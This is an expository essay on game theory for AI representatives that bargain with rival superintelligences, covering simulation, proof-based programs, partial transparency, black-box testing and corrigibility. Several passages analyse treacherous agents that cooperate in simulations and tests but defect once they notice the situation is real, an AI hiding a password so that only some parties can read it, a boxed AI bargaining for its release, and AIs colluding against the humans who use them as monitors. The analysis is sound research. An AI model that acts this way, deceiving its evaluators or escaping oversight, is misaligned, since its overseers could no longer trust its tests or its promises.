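Suppose one pirate defects three-quarters of the time. Each of the others detects this in simulation at most three-quarters of the time, independently of the other. Often at most one of them hires a lawyer, and the defector averages 10.75 gold pieces. If they punish by defecting instead, the defector still averages about 10.66, which is also more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. Under a mild condition about halting, Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs relying only on simulation cannot keep all three pirates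 cooperating. It is still unknown exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain.

The folk theorem does hold without shared randomness if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma in the first section is such a game, because a player's payoff rises by 3 if the other cooperates and falls by 1 if the player cooperates. So a representative and a single rival in that game don't need a common source of random numbers. A large coalition that has to coordinate its punishments might need one, and all its members would have to trust it.

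### When only one side simulates

Simulation can also be one-way, with a rival testing the representative before making a concession. Another of Cooper and colleagues' examples shows that one test may not be enough. One player has $3, which it can keep or send to a partner. Money sent doubles to $6, and the partner either keeps it all or returns $4. Suppose the first player simulates the partner once and sends the money only if the simulated partner returns $4. A partner that keeps everything a quarter of the time passes the test with probability 0.75 and then makes $3 on average, so it averages $2.25 overall. Always returning $4 would earn it only $2. If the first player instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if the partner returns $4 in both, a partner that ever keeps everything earns less on average than one that always returns $4.

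*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to find out exactly what the other will do. In the main example, Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If she trusts the company and it cooperates, each gains $25,000. If it cheats, she loses the $100,000 and it gains $150,000. Without simulation, the company would cheat too often for her to trust it, so she walks away. The example then gives her the option of simulating the AI for $7,000.

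This creates an equilibrium in which they usually cooperate. The company cheats 7% of the time, while Alice simulates the AI with probability 5/6 and trusts it blindly with probability 1/6. If she always checked, the company would never cheat, and she could then save the fee by not checking. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. The old outcome, in which she expects cheating and walks away without checking, is still an equilibrium.

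Cheaper simulation wouldn't make Alice check more often. At $1,000 a check, she would still check five times in six, but the company would cheat only 1% of the time. She has to check just often enough to make the company indifferent between cheating and cooperating, and that frequency doesn't depend on what a check costs her. A representative's rival may therefore sometimes not check even when it can afford to, and the cost of simulation limits how far it can reduce cheating.

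Kovařík and colleagues prove that when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that uses few enough resources makes possible an outcome that is better for both players. In other games, simulation can hurt both. For example, if one business partner can simulate the other and learn the password to the other's savings, the other may foresee the theft and refuse a deal that both would otherwise have wanted. A representative that lets rivals run it has the same problem on a larger scale, because a working copy contains much more than its intentions about one bargain.

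Being able to simulate the other player can hurt the simulator, even when simulation is free and optional. The simulated player can commit to a tougher position, knowing that the simulator will see it and give way. In one of Kovařík and colleagues' games, this cuts the simulator's payoff from 2 to 1.

### A rival that relies on proofs

A representative can't choose how its rivals make decisions. If it simulates and a rival looks for proofs, the two methods have to work together. As the previous section mentioned, Oesterheld showed in 2022 that they do, if one ignores limits on proof length. The argument for DUPOC, the program that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, is short:

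1. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded bot cooperates with DUPOC, DUPOC finds it and cooperates.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, so does the ε-grounded bot. It either cooperates because of the coin toss or copies DUPOC.
3. Together, these say that if the bot's cooperation is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem it is provable, so both cooperate.

The bot copies its opponent, so for DUPOC, playing against it is much like playing against another DUPOC. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its opponent would return its cooperation. It doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because step 2 is already that proof.

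PrudentBot is harder to satisfy because it requires proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. The ε-grounded bot fails this test because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld changed the test to require only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with at least some probability θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is no greater than 1 − ε. If ε is 10%, for example, the bot passes when θ is 90%. When θ is 95%, PrudentBot defects, while the bot still cooperates 10% of the time. A representative using this method would therefore want a small ε, especially if it doesn't know how strict its rivals are.

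Simulation also gets around the difficulty of proving that a search failed, since a simulator can just run the search and watch it fail.

### Running a mind as large as one's own

But the simulator has to carry out the whole search, and the same is true against DUPOC. More generally, a simulator has to repeat all the reasoning behind its opponent's decision, as many times as the chain requires. If a rival's own reasoning takes a day on comparable hardware, nine simulations take nine days. With ε at 0.1, about one chain in ten has 22 simulations or more. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post that compares simulation with proof, lists long running times as a drawback of Oesterheld's program.

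Filan objected that most of this work is wasteful, since two ε-grounded bots keep simulating each other until a coin toss ends the chain, whereas the proof that two FairBots cooperate doesn't get longer as ε shrinks. Oesterheld agreed and suggested that the program could first analyse both pieces of code, much as a compiler looks for ways to speed up software. If it recognised two ε-grounded bots, it would infer that the chain must begin with cooperation and that every later step copies it. It could then cooperate without running any simulations.

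That works if the copying rule is a few readable lines. If the rule exists only as a pattern in a neural network's weights, recognising it is as hard as interpreting the network, the problem simulation was supposed to avoid. A representative's designers could keep the rule in a small separate program that calls the network only when necessary, but the rival would still need assurance that this program controls what the representative does.

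### A simulated agent that can tell

In Cooper and colleagues' model, a program can't detect that it is being simulated, because it receives the same kind of input either way, namely the other programs' code and random numbers. An AI in a real negotiation has much more information. It may have months of correspondence, live data, and some control over physical equipment, and a simulator would have to fake all of it convincingly.

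A treacherous agent wouldn't need to be very good at spotting the difference. Suppose it cooperates unless it notices some clue that the situation is real, and then defects. Let *h* be the probability that it notices the clue in reality and *f* the probability that it mistakenly notices it in a simulation. Against the ε-grounded bot, its expected payoff is

2 + *h* − 3(1 − ε)*f*.

An honest agent earns 2, so a treacherous one does better if *h* is more than 3(1 − ε) times *f*. If ε is 0.1, the clue only has to be more than 2.7 times as likely in reality as in a simulation. An agent that could always tell reality from a simulation would cooperate in every simulation, defect in reality and earn 3.

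Kovařík and colleagues expect it to become harder to keep agents from knowing they are simulated as situations get more complicated and AI agents more capable. Running more simulations wouldn't help against an agent that can tell, because it would behave well in all of them. A representative could make itself easier to test by basing its decision only on inputs that a rival can reproduce exactly, such as the text of an agreement and the code of the parties. But if the agreement depends on what the other side does in the world, such as handing over promised resources, the representative has to respond to outside evidence, from which it could also learn that the situation is real.

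## What happens when the evidence about a policy is incomplete

Proof and simulation both start from the opponent's exact code. A rival may have much less information, perhaps some test results and a rough idea of how humans trained the representative. People routinely deal with one another with incomplete evidence, and philosophers have tried to work out how good that evidence has to be before keeping one's word is in one's interest.

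### Gauthier's translucent agents

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that even an agent with no concern for others has reason to become one that keeps fair agreements. He compared two types of agent. A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the option that benefits it most, so it defects in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates when it expects the other player to cooperate, and otherwise defects. Gauthier called people *translucent* because others can judge fairly reliably, but not perfectly, which type they are.

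Suppose that a share *r* of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability *m* and both cooperate. Otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, it mistakes the other for its own type with probability *e* and cooperates with a defector. With the payoffs from the first section, the two types can expect:

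- constrained maximiser: 2*rm* − (1 − *r*)*e*
- straightforward maximiser: 3*re*

The constrained maximiser does better if *m*/*e* is greater than 1 + 1/(2*r*). Gauthier scaled the payoffs so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. This turns 3, 2, 0 and −1 into 1, 3/4, 1/4 and 0 but doesn't change the condition.

Mutual recognition has to be more than twice as likely as exploitation if half the population are constrained maximisers, more than six times as likely if a tenth are, and more than 51 times as likely if one in a hundred are.

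This condition is on a ratio, whereas the first section required a gap of more than 1/3 between two probabilities. The representative in that section cooperated whatever its evidence about the rival, so it lost 1 whenever the rival defected. But a constrained maximiser that fails to recognise a partner only misses a deal. If half the population is constrained, it can meet the condition while recognising only one partner in ten, as long as defectors fool it less than one time in twenty.

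*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) extended the model to allow accidental exploitation, as when one constrained maximiser recognises another that doesn't recognise it. With the payoffs here, such accidents don't weaken Gauthier's case, because one player gets 3 and the other −1, so on average they still do better than if both had defected. Franssen's more serious objection is that Gauthier's argument arguably works only for a single agent joining a population of rule-followers who don't choose their own dispositions rationally. A representative's rivals would choose theirs rationally. If they all always defect, *r* is 0 and constraint has no advantage, however well the representative can recognise other agents' dispositions.

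Capraro and Halpern (2016) use "translucent" in a slightly different sense, to mean that each player thinks the other may notice if it switches to defection. Suppose a player expects cooperation and believes that, if it switched, the other would notice and defect in return with probability *a*. Defecting then earns 3(1 − *a*) on average, so cooperating is better if *a* is greater than 1/3. This is the same gap as in the first section, but the probabilities come from the player's own beliefs. Whether those beliefs are correct depends on what the other player can observe.

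### Programs that see only a belief

Duclaux and colleagues, whose machine-checked proofs covered programs that read each other's full code, also modeled *partial transparency*. Both players choose from the same known list of programs. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program on the list. A *transparency map* sets the belief each program produces in its opponent. If the belief always gives probability 1 to the true program, the players have full transparency. If the belief is the same no matter which program the opponent chose, the programs get no information about each other, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the ordinary game.

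A program such as DUPOC, which defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, needs a new rule when it has only probabilities for which program it faces. The modified version looks for a proof about each candidate separately. It adds up the probabilities of the candidates it can prove would cooperate, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its *caution*. Suppose its caution is 80% and it assigns 50% to DUPOC, 35% to CooperateBot and 15% to DefectBot. It can prove that the first two would cooperate, and their probabilities add up to 85%, so it cooperates.

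If the opponent turns out to be DefectBot, DUPOC gets −1. DUPOC is therefore no longer unexploitable, which was its main attraction. The proofs are still sound, but they may be about programs it isn't facing. They also describe how each candidate acts when it is certain which program it faces, and a real opponent may be as unsure as DUPOC is.

Duclaux and colleagues were mainly interested in preventing cooperation between AIs that check each other's work for humans, because such cooperation would be collusion against the humans. A representative wants its rivals to cooperate with it, but the same mathematics applies.

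### Undetectable deviations

An *undetectable deviation* is a change in what a program does that leaves the opponent's evidence about it unchanged. A player has undetectable deviations in the sense the theorem requires if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive and any move, some other program looks the same to the opponent and makes that move when it receives that belief.

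Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure equilibria (those in which neither player picks its program at random) are exactly the pure equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. The argument is short:

1. Suppose that two programs are in equilibrium and both cooperate.
2. The representative's designers could replace their program with one that looks the same to the rival but defects.
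3. The rival's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates. The representative now gets 3 instead of 2.
4. The designers gain by switching, so the original pair wasn't in equilibrium after all.

The same reasoning rules out any outcome in which a player would gain by changing only its own move. Mutual defection remains possible because two programs that always defect, whatever their evidence, are in equilibrium under every transparency map.

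One opaque player is enough to prevent cooperation. If only the representative has undetectable deviations, step 2 still applies to it, so it defects in every pure equilibrium. The rival would get −1 by cooperating and can guarantee itself at least 0 by always defecting, so it defects too. A more intelligent rival with the same evidence wouldn't help, because the evidence would be the same whether or not the representative made one of these deviations.

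### An experiment with eight programs

The theorem covers evidence that can't separate a cooperator from a defector at all. To study partial evidence, Duclaux and colleagues used CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and four programs that simulate how the opponent plays against simple test programs. One of the four, for example, copies whatever the opponent does to CooperateBot.

The signals were either behavioural or syntactic. With behavioural signals, programs look alike if they make the same moves against most of the eight programs, and with syntactic signals, if a few edits would turn the structure of one's code into the other's. Either way, the belief gives most weight to the true opponent and less to programs further from it.

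Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1. With eight equally likely programs, a transparency of 0.48 leaves, on average, about as much uncertainty as there would be with only three. They raised transparency in steps of 0.01, found the equilibria at each step, and repeated this for different levels of caution. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

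| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation becomes possible abruptly as transparency rises. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative one appears. Programs with a caution of 0.5 need a transparency of only 0.07, which leaves about as much doubt as ruling out one of eight equally likely candidates. Programs with a caution of 1 need certainty, which only full transparency provides.

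Mutual defection remained an equilibrium throughout, so Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. At or above the threshold, every population ended in full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where the populations cycled and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

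The theorem can't explain the defection below the thresholds. Each of the eight programs produces a slightly different belief as soon as transparency is above 0, so none has a perfect double. The defection happens because the programs don't respond to such small differences. Near 0, the modified DUPOC assigns nearly equal probability to all eight opponents and can prove cooperation for only three of them. With a caution of 0.5, it therefore defects against everyone, including copies of itself. A rival may have evidence that distinguishes an honest representative from a treacherous one and still treat both the same.

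### What eight programs leave out

The players in the experiment know all eight programs and are unsure only which one they face. None of the eight was written to imitate another, though a treacherous designer would try that first. Duclaux and colleagues did test two extra programs designed to be difficult, but only at full transparency. One cooperates with every program except DUPOC, and the other with every program except CUPOD. With both in the library, 97.5% of the simulated populations reached full cooperation, down from 100%. At full transparency, DUPOC can identify the program that targets it, but a good imitation under partial transparency would be harder to deal with.

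All the programs in a given run are also equally cautious, whereas a real rival would choose its own level of caution. It would want to be more cautious with a counterpart that had more to gain from betrayal, and the table suggests that the evidence would then have to be much better.

The table assumes one answer to the unsolved problem about proof lengths described earlier, and that answer determines the results of two of the pairings among the eight programs. Even the pattern of a single threshold depends on this assumption. With the other answer, high transparency still supports full cooperation. But at the higher levels of caution, cooperation also appears at some low levels of transparency, disappears as transparency rises, and then returns. More information therefore doesn't always help, and Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether there is any general rule.

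The figure of 0.48 applies only to this library. Calculating transparency for a real AI in the same way would require a complete list of the programs it might be, with a probability for each. For real AIs, it might still be true that cooperation doesn't always require certainty, and that the amount of evidence needed rises steeply with caution.

### Seeing only how similar the other program is

Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave programs even less information in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). Each program receives one number, which measures how differently the two programs make the decision at hand. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or the programs might be able to detect that they come from the same code base.

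Their main example uses the same Prisoner's Dilemma as the first section, with 1 added to every payoff. Each program receives a number and cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold. The number is the distance between the two programs' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both thresholds are 1, the distance is 0, so neither program ever receives a number above 1 and both always cooperate.

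Now suppose one player lowers its threshold by a small amount *d*. This raises the number that both programs see by *d*. The player that switched now cooperates with probability 1 − 2*d*, and its opponent with probability 1 − *d*. In the first section's payoffs, the switch earns

3(1 − *d*) − (1 − 2*d*) = 2 − *d*,

which is less than 2. Very noisy evidence is enough here because a program can't become more treacherous without also looking more different. The example has no undetectable deviations, by construction.

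Oesterheld and colleagues also proved a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's, in which each outcome is an equilibrium under some measure of difference, and the measure needs to report only 0 or 1. Their construction reports 0 if both players submitted the agreed programs and 1 otherwise. A single bit can therefore replace the full source code, provided that it carries the right information and both sides believe it. If the measure always reports the same number, the equilibria are those of the ordinary game.

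Similarity also helps players choose among many possible bargains, some of them very lopsided, which is a problem that access to full source code doesn't solve. Two programs that treat each other differently can't be very similar. For symmetric games like this one, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* shows that under some natural conditions on the similarity measure, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff. The result doesn't cover asymmetric games, though, and a representative and its rivals may have very different resources and options.

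Reaching a cooperative equilibrium by training was harder than proving that one exists. When Oesterheld and colleagues randomly initialized two neural networks and trained each in turn to respond as well as possible to the other, the networks usually ended up defecting. They reached partly cooperative equilibria only when they were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

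*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a paper on cooperation between language models, represents the similarity between two players by a number *b*. A player considering a change of strategy gives weight *b* to the possibility that the other player makes the same change. With the payoffs here, cooperating more often lowers the player's payoff by 1 for certain and raises it by 3 with weight *b*. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only symmetric equilibrium if *b* is above 1/3, and mutual defection is the only one if *b* is below it. Copies of one model might well have a *b* above 1/3. There is no obvious reason to expect this of a representative and a rival with different developers and different goals, unless each could check how the other decides.

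### Testing from the outside

Evidence about today's AI systems comes mostly from *black-box testing*, in which the tester gives a system inputs and observes its outputs without looking inside. Duclaux and colleagues point out that this leaves room for undetectable deviations. A program can do anything on untested inputs without changing the evidence. As with simulation, tests deter treachery only if the AI can't distinguish the real situation from a test. The worry that it can is usually called *evaluation awareness*.

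Suppose a rival tests the representative in one situation drawn at random from a large pool, and the real situation comes from the same pool. A representative that would defect in a share *s* of these situations passes with probability 1 − *s* and then earns 2 + *s* on average. If it fails, the rival defects and the representative gets at most 0. Its overall average is therefore at most (1 − *s*)(2 + *s*), which for any *s* above 0 is less than the 2 it would earn by never defecting. So one test makes honesty the better policy, unless the representative can recognise the real situation as outside the pool.

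Nate Soares, an AI theorist and close collaborator of Yudkowsky, expects a superintelligence to know when it has reached the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any test could. An AI could look for signs of that power, such as the answer to a problem that is very hard to solve but easy to check. It could also watch how a stock market responds to its trades, since faking the response might require simulating a great many human traders. These examples concern humans testing a superintelligence. A rival superintelligence could build much better tests, but they would still have to imitate a world that contains the rival itself.

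### A traitor that looks the same

Soares has also made an argument about trust that closely resembles the theorem on undetectable deviations. He imagines people have an AI locked in a box. It wants only paperclips, and it offers them half the universe if they let it out. They look at its code and don't fully understand it, but they guess there is a 50% chance it will keep its promise. That would give them a quarter of the universe on average, which sounds better than whatever the next AI would give them, so they release it.

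Soares argues that people who release an AI on a guess that it will keep its promise will get nothing. The same guess would have led them to release a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, which would end up with twice as many paperclips. Keeping the promise therefore gains the AI nothing, even if it is capable of keeping promises. Soares grants that people who examined many AIs would probably approve the trustworthy ones more often. But this AI has a reason to keep its promise only if they would have kept it locked up had it been going to cheat.

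A dishonest AI in this position would want to seem readable even more than an honest one would want to be readable. Soares adds that an AI could make itself readable to only some parties. It might hide a password in its workings that another superintelligence could find but humans couldn't, then cooperate with anyone able to find it and betray everyone else. So if a strong rival trusts a representative, that is no evidence that a weaker rival can trust it.

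The less an AI gives up by keeping its promise, the less sensitive the other side's decision has to be. In general, keeping the promise is worthwhile if the gap between the two probabilities, multiplied by the value of the other side's cooperation, exceeds the value of what the AI gives up. In the Prisoner's Dilemma here, the other side's cooperation is worth 3 and the AI gives up 1, so the gap must exceed 1/3. Soares considers an objector who asks for only one star system instead of half the universe, or roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. The objector argues that there is surely at least a 10⁻²⁴ chance that people could tell whether the AI would hand it over.

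Soares thinks a superintelligence could rule out even that. It can wait until after its release, study what the people did, and see that they were looking in the wrong place. Becoming that certain takes about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide, which isn't much for a mind that can spend a star's resources on the question. This is convincing if the people really were guessing. It is much weaker if they understood part of the relevant machinery, and weaker still if a rival superintelligence did the checking. Cheap promises should be easier to make credible than expensive ones. (Soares also argues that anyone able to check such a bargain could build a friendly AI instead; see "Whether rivals must verify the AI's values or only its policy".)

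The same goes for a rival that trusts the representative only because AIs built to serve humans tend to keep their word. If humans could have sent a traitor that looked exactly the same, the rival would have trusted it too.

Both Soares's argument and the theorem assume that such a traitor was available. Whether it was depends on the humans' abilities as well as the rival's. Suppose the humans could have produced a convincing traitor only through a second training run, and the rival would have noticed the electricity that run used. Then even if the rival understands very little of the representative's code, it may still have evidence that would have been different if the humans had planned to cheat.

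## Whether rivals must verify the AI's values or only its policy

Proofs, simulations and tests can give a rival evidence about what the representative will do without necessarily revealing whether its values match those of humans. How much the designers must make readable depends on whether a rival also needs to know its values.

### The same program with different goals

Suppose humans can choose between two AIs to represent them, one that shares their goals and one whose only goal is paperclips. Either AI would irrevocably hand the decision to DUPOC, a program that defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and whose code makes no reference to goals. DUPOC's response depends only on the rival's code, so any program the rival submits earns it the same payoff against either AI. The rival therefore gains nothing by learning which AI it faces. This is an inference from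 the payoff table, not a published theorem. It requires that the two sides meet only once, the two AIs' policies match completely, and the rival cares only about its own payoff.

Knowing only the representative's goals would be much less useful than knowing its policy, since even an AI devoted to humanity can gain by betrayal. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that someone could retell the Prisoner's Dilemma so that betrayal is the most altruistic choice for each player, without changing the mathematics.

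The AI with the hidden password keeps its word only to those who can read it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this kind of AI to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and dishonest with customers who look gullible. A superintelligence could do business with such an AI even if the AI didn't care about the superintelligence at all.

The principals, unlike the rival, need to know the representative's values. The representative's payoff of 2 goes to whatever it values, so if it wants paperclips, humans get nothing. Principals who are 60% sure that their representative is aligned can expect only 1.2 from a deal in which the rival is certain of 2. Proving to the rival that the representative runs DUPOC doesn't raise that 60%. The principals therefore have to verify alignment before they send the representative, using whatever methods humans can manage. The rival only has to verify that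 the representative runs DUPOC, which is easier, and it has a superintelligence to do so.

### A policy for situations nobody has listed

That argument depends on the rival being able to check the whole policy, which is easy when the only moves are to cooperate and defect. A settlement over a galaxy's resources would have to last through situations that neither side foresaw. If keeping the agreement depended on just 100 yes-or-no facts, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. The rival would need a short description from which it could predict the representative's behaviour in all of them, and the representative's goals may be the shortest one available. Someone who knows that a chess program plays to win can predict that it will usually take an undefended queen, even in a position that has never occurred.

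Verifying an AI's goals isn't enough on its own, since two AIs with the same goals can have different policies. A general rule, such as "Never enter the rival's half", can also cover any number of cases without mentioning goals. So the rival's inability to foresee every situation is a reason to want a compact description of the policy, but not necessarily a description of values. The rule will probably fail to settle some cases, perhaps because new technology makes it unclear what counts as entering. The rival would then want to know what the representative is trying to achieve.

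The balance of power may also change. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of ways AI systems might bind themselves, notes that most agents would be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they planned to do when the stakes were high. A long record of kept promises is therefore weak evidence about a final promise that one side could break by wiping out the other. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces in the eighteenth century. The East India Company offered to help him become Nawab, and soon afterwards the company effectively ruled Bengal.

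The representative will change if it keeps learning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a weaker AI can't necessarily bind the superintelligence it later becomes, even if it sincerely wants to. They compare this, with some caution, to most adults not feeling bound by promises they made at four. The rival therefore has to predict the system that will exist when the promise falls due. Designers could freeze the representative's code, but then it couldn't learn from experience. If it does keep learning, its goals might survive better than a rule of conduct would, because an AI has a reason to make sure its successors share its goals. But an AI may also have reason to rewrite its goals to bargain better, as Miller and colleagues argued.

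*Strategic delegation* is a middle course between checking one rule and checking everything the representative values. In economics, the term describes a principal appointing an agent whose incentives differ from the principal's own. The survey's example is a manager whose only job is to keep a company in the market, whatever the profits, and who will therefore respond differently when a competitor threatens to enter. Similarly, humans might give the representative an aversion to breaking its word that lowers its payoff by 2 units in the payoff table whenever it does so. Betraying a cooperative rival would then be worth 3 − 2 = 1 to it, less than the 2 it gets from cooperating. The rival would have to verify that aversion, which is a value, but could ignore the representative's other values. However, the rival must already have grounds to believe that the representative has these modified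 incentives, a difficulty the survey credits to Oesterheld and Conitzer. A delegate as complicated internally as its principal may be no easier to verify.

### Merging goals

An agreement to merge goals does require the goals to be readable. If each AI's goals took the form of a *utility function*, a formula that scores every outcome by how much the AI wants it, the two AIs could combine their functions and let a single system pursue the result.

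Suppose there are 20 stars. Humans value ten of them at 3 each and the other ten at 1 each, and the rival values them the other way round. If the two sides split each group equally, each side gets 5 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 20. A merged system that maximised the total value to both sides would give each side the ten stars it prefers, worth 30 to that side. It could also keep finding such trades in situations that the drafters of a treaty had not foreseen.

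If Anyone Builds It describes a related arrangement. Two superintelligences jointly supervise the construction of a third that both trust, and hand over power in small portions until the third can carry out the deal itself. If each hands over 1% at a time, a cheat gains about 1% before the other side stops. In either arrangement, the rival's main task is to check the new system's goals, which both sides can design to be readable from the start. It still has to check that the representative will hand over the power it promised, but this is again a question about policy. (A side might get a better share by misstating what it wants; see "How a readable policy affects the bargain".)

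All this depends on goals that someone can write down. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that the idea fits current AI poorly, because progress comes mostly from training ever larger systems and much less from understanding how general intelligence works.

### What the promise refers to

A rival may know that the representative keeps its promises and still not know what it has promised. Soares makes this point with an example in which humans can somehow read the decision procedure of an AI that wants paperclips. The humans want half the universe turned into diamonds. They tell the AI that a diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bound to four others in a tetrahedral pattern, but the AI could satisfy that description with something worthless to them. They have to specify what they want in the terms the AI uses to plan. If they want whatever is good and not just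 diamonds, they face the whole problem of *outer alignment*, which is to specify correctly what an AI should pursue.

A superintelligence would probably know what people meant better than they did, but it could understand their meaning perfectly and still be committed to something else. Whoever checks the promise has to find the right concept inside the commitment and make sure that no other part of the AI will later overwrite it.

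How much a rival must verify depends on what it wants from the deal. If each side takes its share of the resources and builds what it likes with them, the agreement only has to define the shares and rule out interference, so the human-aligned AI wouldn't need to know what the rival values. If the AI promised to manage some of its own territory for the rival's benefit, it would need the rival's concept of a benefit, and the rival would have to check that the AI had the right one. Rivals can avoid most of this trouble by asking for resources instead of services. This is an inference from Soares's argument, which he made about humans who couldn't simply take their half and build a good future with it.

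But even a boundary is hard to define formally. The definition must settle, for example, whether sending a radio signal into the rival's half or creating a new AI near the border counts as interference. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *If Anyone Builds It* that no known theorem can both be proved for an AI acting in an unknown environment and guarantee that the AI will be great for everyone. A rival doesn't need that guarantee, but it does need proofs that hold in an unknown environment.

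### Predicting the humans as well

AI safety researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct, overrule or shut it down. Humans have good reason to want this, since they may have made a mistake in building the AI that represents them. But it makes everything their representative promises depend on the humans not ordering otherwise. Some AI theorists therefore suspect that corrigibility is incompatible with close cooperation between AIs, because another AI can't trust the representative's promises more than it trusts the humans who can cancel them.

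Alignment doesn't remove this problem and may make it worse. An AI that carries out its principals' intentions will help them break a treaty if they intend to.

Suppose that the representative runs a conditional program like DUPOC, but that humans will overrule it with probability *o* and make it defect after the rival has cooperated. A rival that cooperates then expects

2(1 − *o*) − *o* = 2 − 3*o*,

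and one that defects gets 0. Cooperating is better as long as *o* is below 2/3, which looks generous. But the chance of an override builds up over time. If it is 1% a year, the chance that humans will have overruled the representative at least once passes 2/3 after about 110 years. This treats a late betrayal as being as costly as an early one, which overstates the damage. It also treats overrides as random, which probably understates the risk. The humans would be most tempted to overrule the representative just after the rival had handed over its share and lost the means to take it back.

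Because the humans can overrule their AI, the rival has to predict the humans too. A superintelligence might be very good at that in the short run, but a decision a century away would depend on people who don't exist yet and on institutions that may have changed greatly. The rival could also try to persuade the humans to overrule their AI in its favour.

One response is that this argument conflates two human needs, a way to make binding commitments and a way to delegate to an AI. If humans could bind themselves by any means, they could leave a corrigible AI to act within those limits. This is right, but the AI representative was supposed to be how humans would make binding commitments.

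A more practical proposal is escrow. A simple device that nobody controls holds the resources and releases them when certain conditions are met, so the humans keep control of the AI and give up control only of those resources. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses devices of this kind, including Soviet nuclear controls that sensors alone could presumably have triggered. An outsider can understand how such devices work, but they can't represent a complicated agreement, and they respond badly to surprises. Unusual weather is one cause of mistaken near-launches, according to the survey. A clever party might also arrange the surroundings in advance so that the device fails.

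Humans could instead give up the power to overrule the representative only for the short time a purchase takes. This works if both sides deliver at once, but not for a promise to leave each other alone forever. Or humans could agree to overrule it only with the rival's consent. They could then correct a mistake that hurt both sides, but to correct one that hurt only themselves, they would have to offer the rival something in return.

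A separate "treaty AI" that enforced the agreement couldn't answer to either side. A court might have the power to correct it, but then both sides would have to predict the court. Each of these arrangements requires the humans to give up some control, so they would first want to be very sure that their representative is aligned, even though the rival doesn't need to verify this.

### Why not build a friendly AI instead?

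Soares thinks that anyone who could verify such a bargain wouldn't need one. He argues that if people can't tell from an AI's code that it will do good things unconditionally, they can't tell that it will do them because of a bargain, which is a more complicated property. He imagines a superintelligence with uncontrolled goals that its makers keep suspended on a disk. They run it only if it first writes the code of a new AI that they can see would use 0.1% of the universe for paperclips and the rest for what humanity wants. If it refuses, they try a different superintelligence. People able to check that code wouldn't have to give away half the universe, and they could probably write a friendly AI themselves with some more work.

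The AIs might hold out for more than 0.1% of the universe. Suppose the humans might create any of 100 AIs with different goals, all equally likely. If every one of them would accept 0.1%, each can expect 0.001% on average. If they would all hold out for half and the humans would give in, each can expect 0.5%. The AIs might reason this way without communicating, and the humans' threat to try another one would then be useless. But this objection affects only how much of the universe the humans have to give up. They would still have to be able to read the new AI's code, and Soares thinks this ability makes the bargain unnecessary.

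His argument applies fully to the principals. They can't avoid the alignment problem by sending a representative to bargain for them, because they first have to verify that it will use what it wins for their benefit.

Soares's argument is much less convincing when applied to a rival, which he doesn't do himself. The rival is a superintelligence, and the representative's designers have tried to make the representative readable, which ought to make both good will and conditional promises easier to verify. The argument depends on good will being simpler than a conditional promise. This is plausible when the promise is to do good things, because the checker then has to find the concept of good in either case. But a promise to exchange one set of stars for another doesn't involve that concept, and could be far simpler than good will towards the rival.

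Soares's alternative is also available only to someone deciding which AI to create. A rival that wants staples can build as many staple-loving AIs as it likes, but that wouldn't give it any of humanity's resources, which it could get only by trading or fighting.

A version of the argument still holds if the rival wants services. A representative that promised to look after the rival's interests in whatever situations arose would need something close to good will towards the rival. A rival able to verify that good will could instead ask for the resources and build its own AI to manage them.

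### Superintelligences that certify alignment

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) requires superintelligences to verify one another's alignment, which is a stronger demand than verifying policy alone. Humans keep several very different superintelligences in isolated "boxes", where the AIs can't communicate with humans or directly with one another. The AIs may modify themselves, with the others' approval, until they become aligned. An AI that thinks it has succeeded submits a proof in ordinary language, and external monitors attach a description of its current hardware and software. The other AIs then judge the proof without seeing one another's verdicts.

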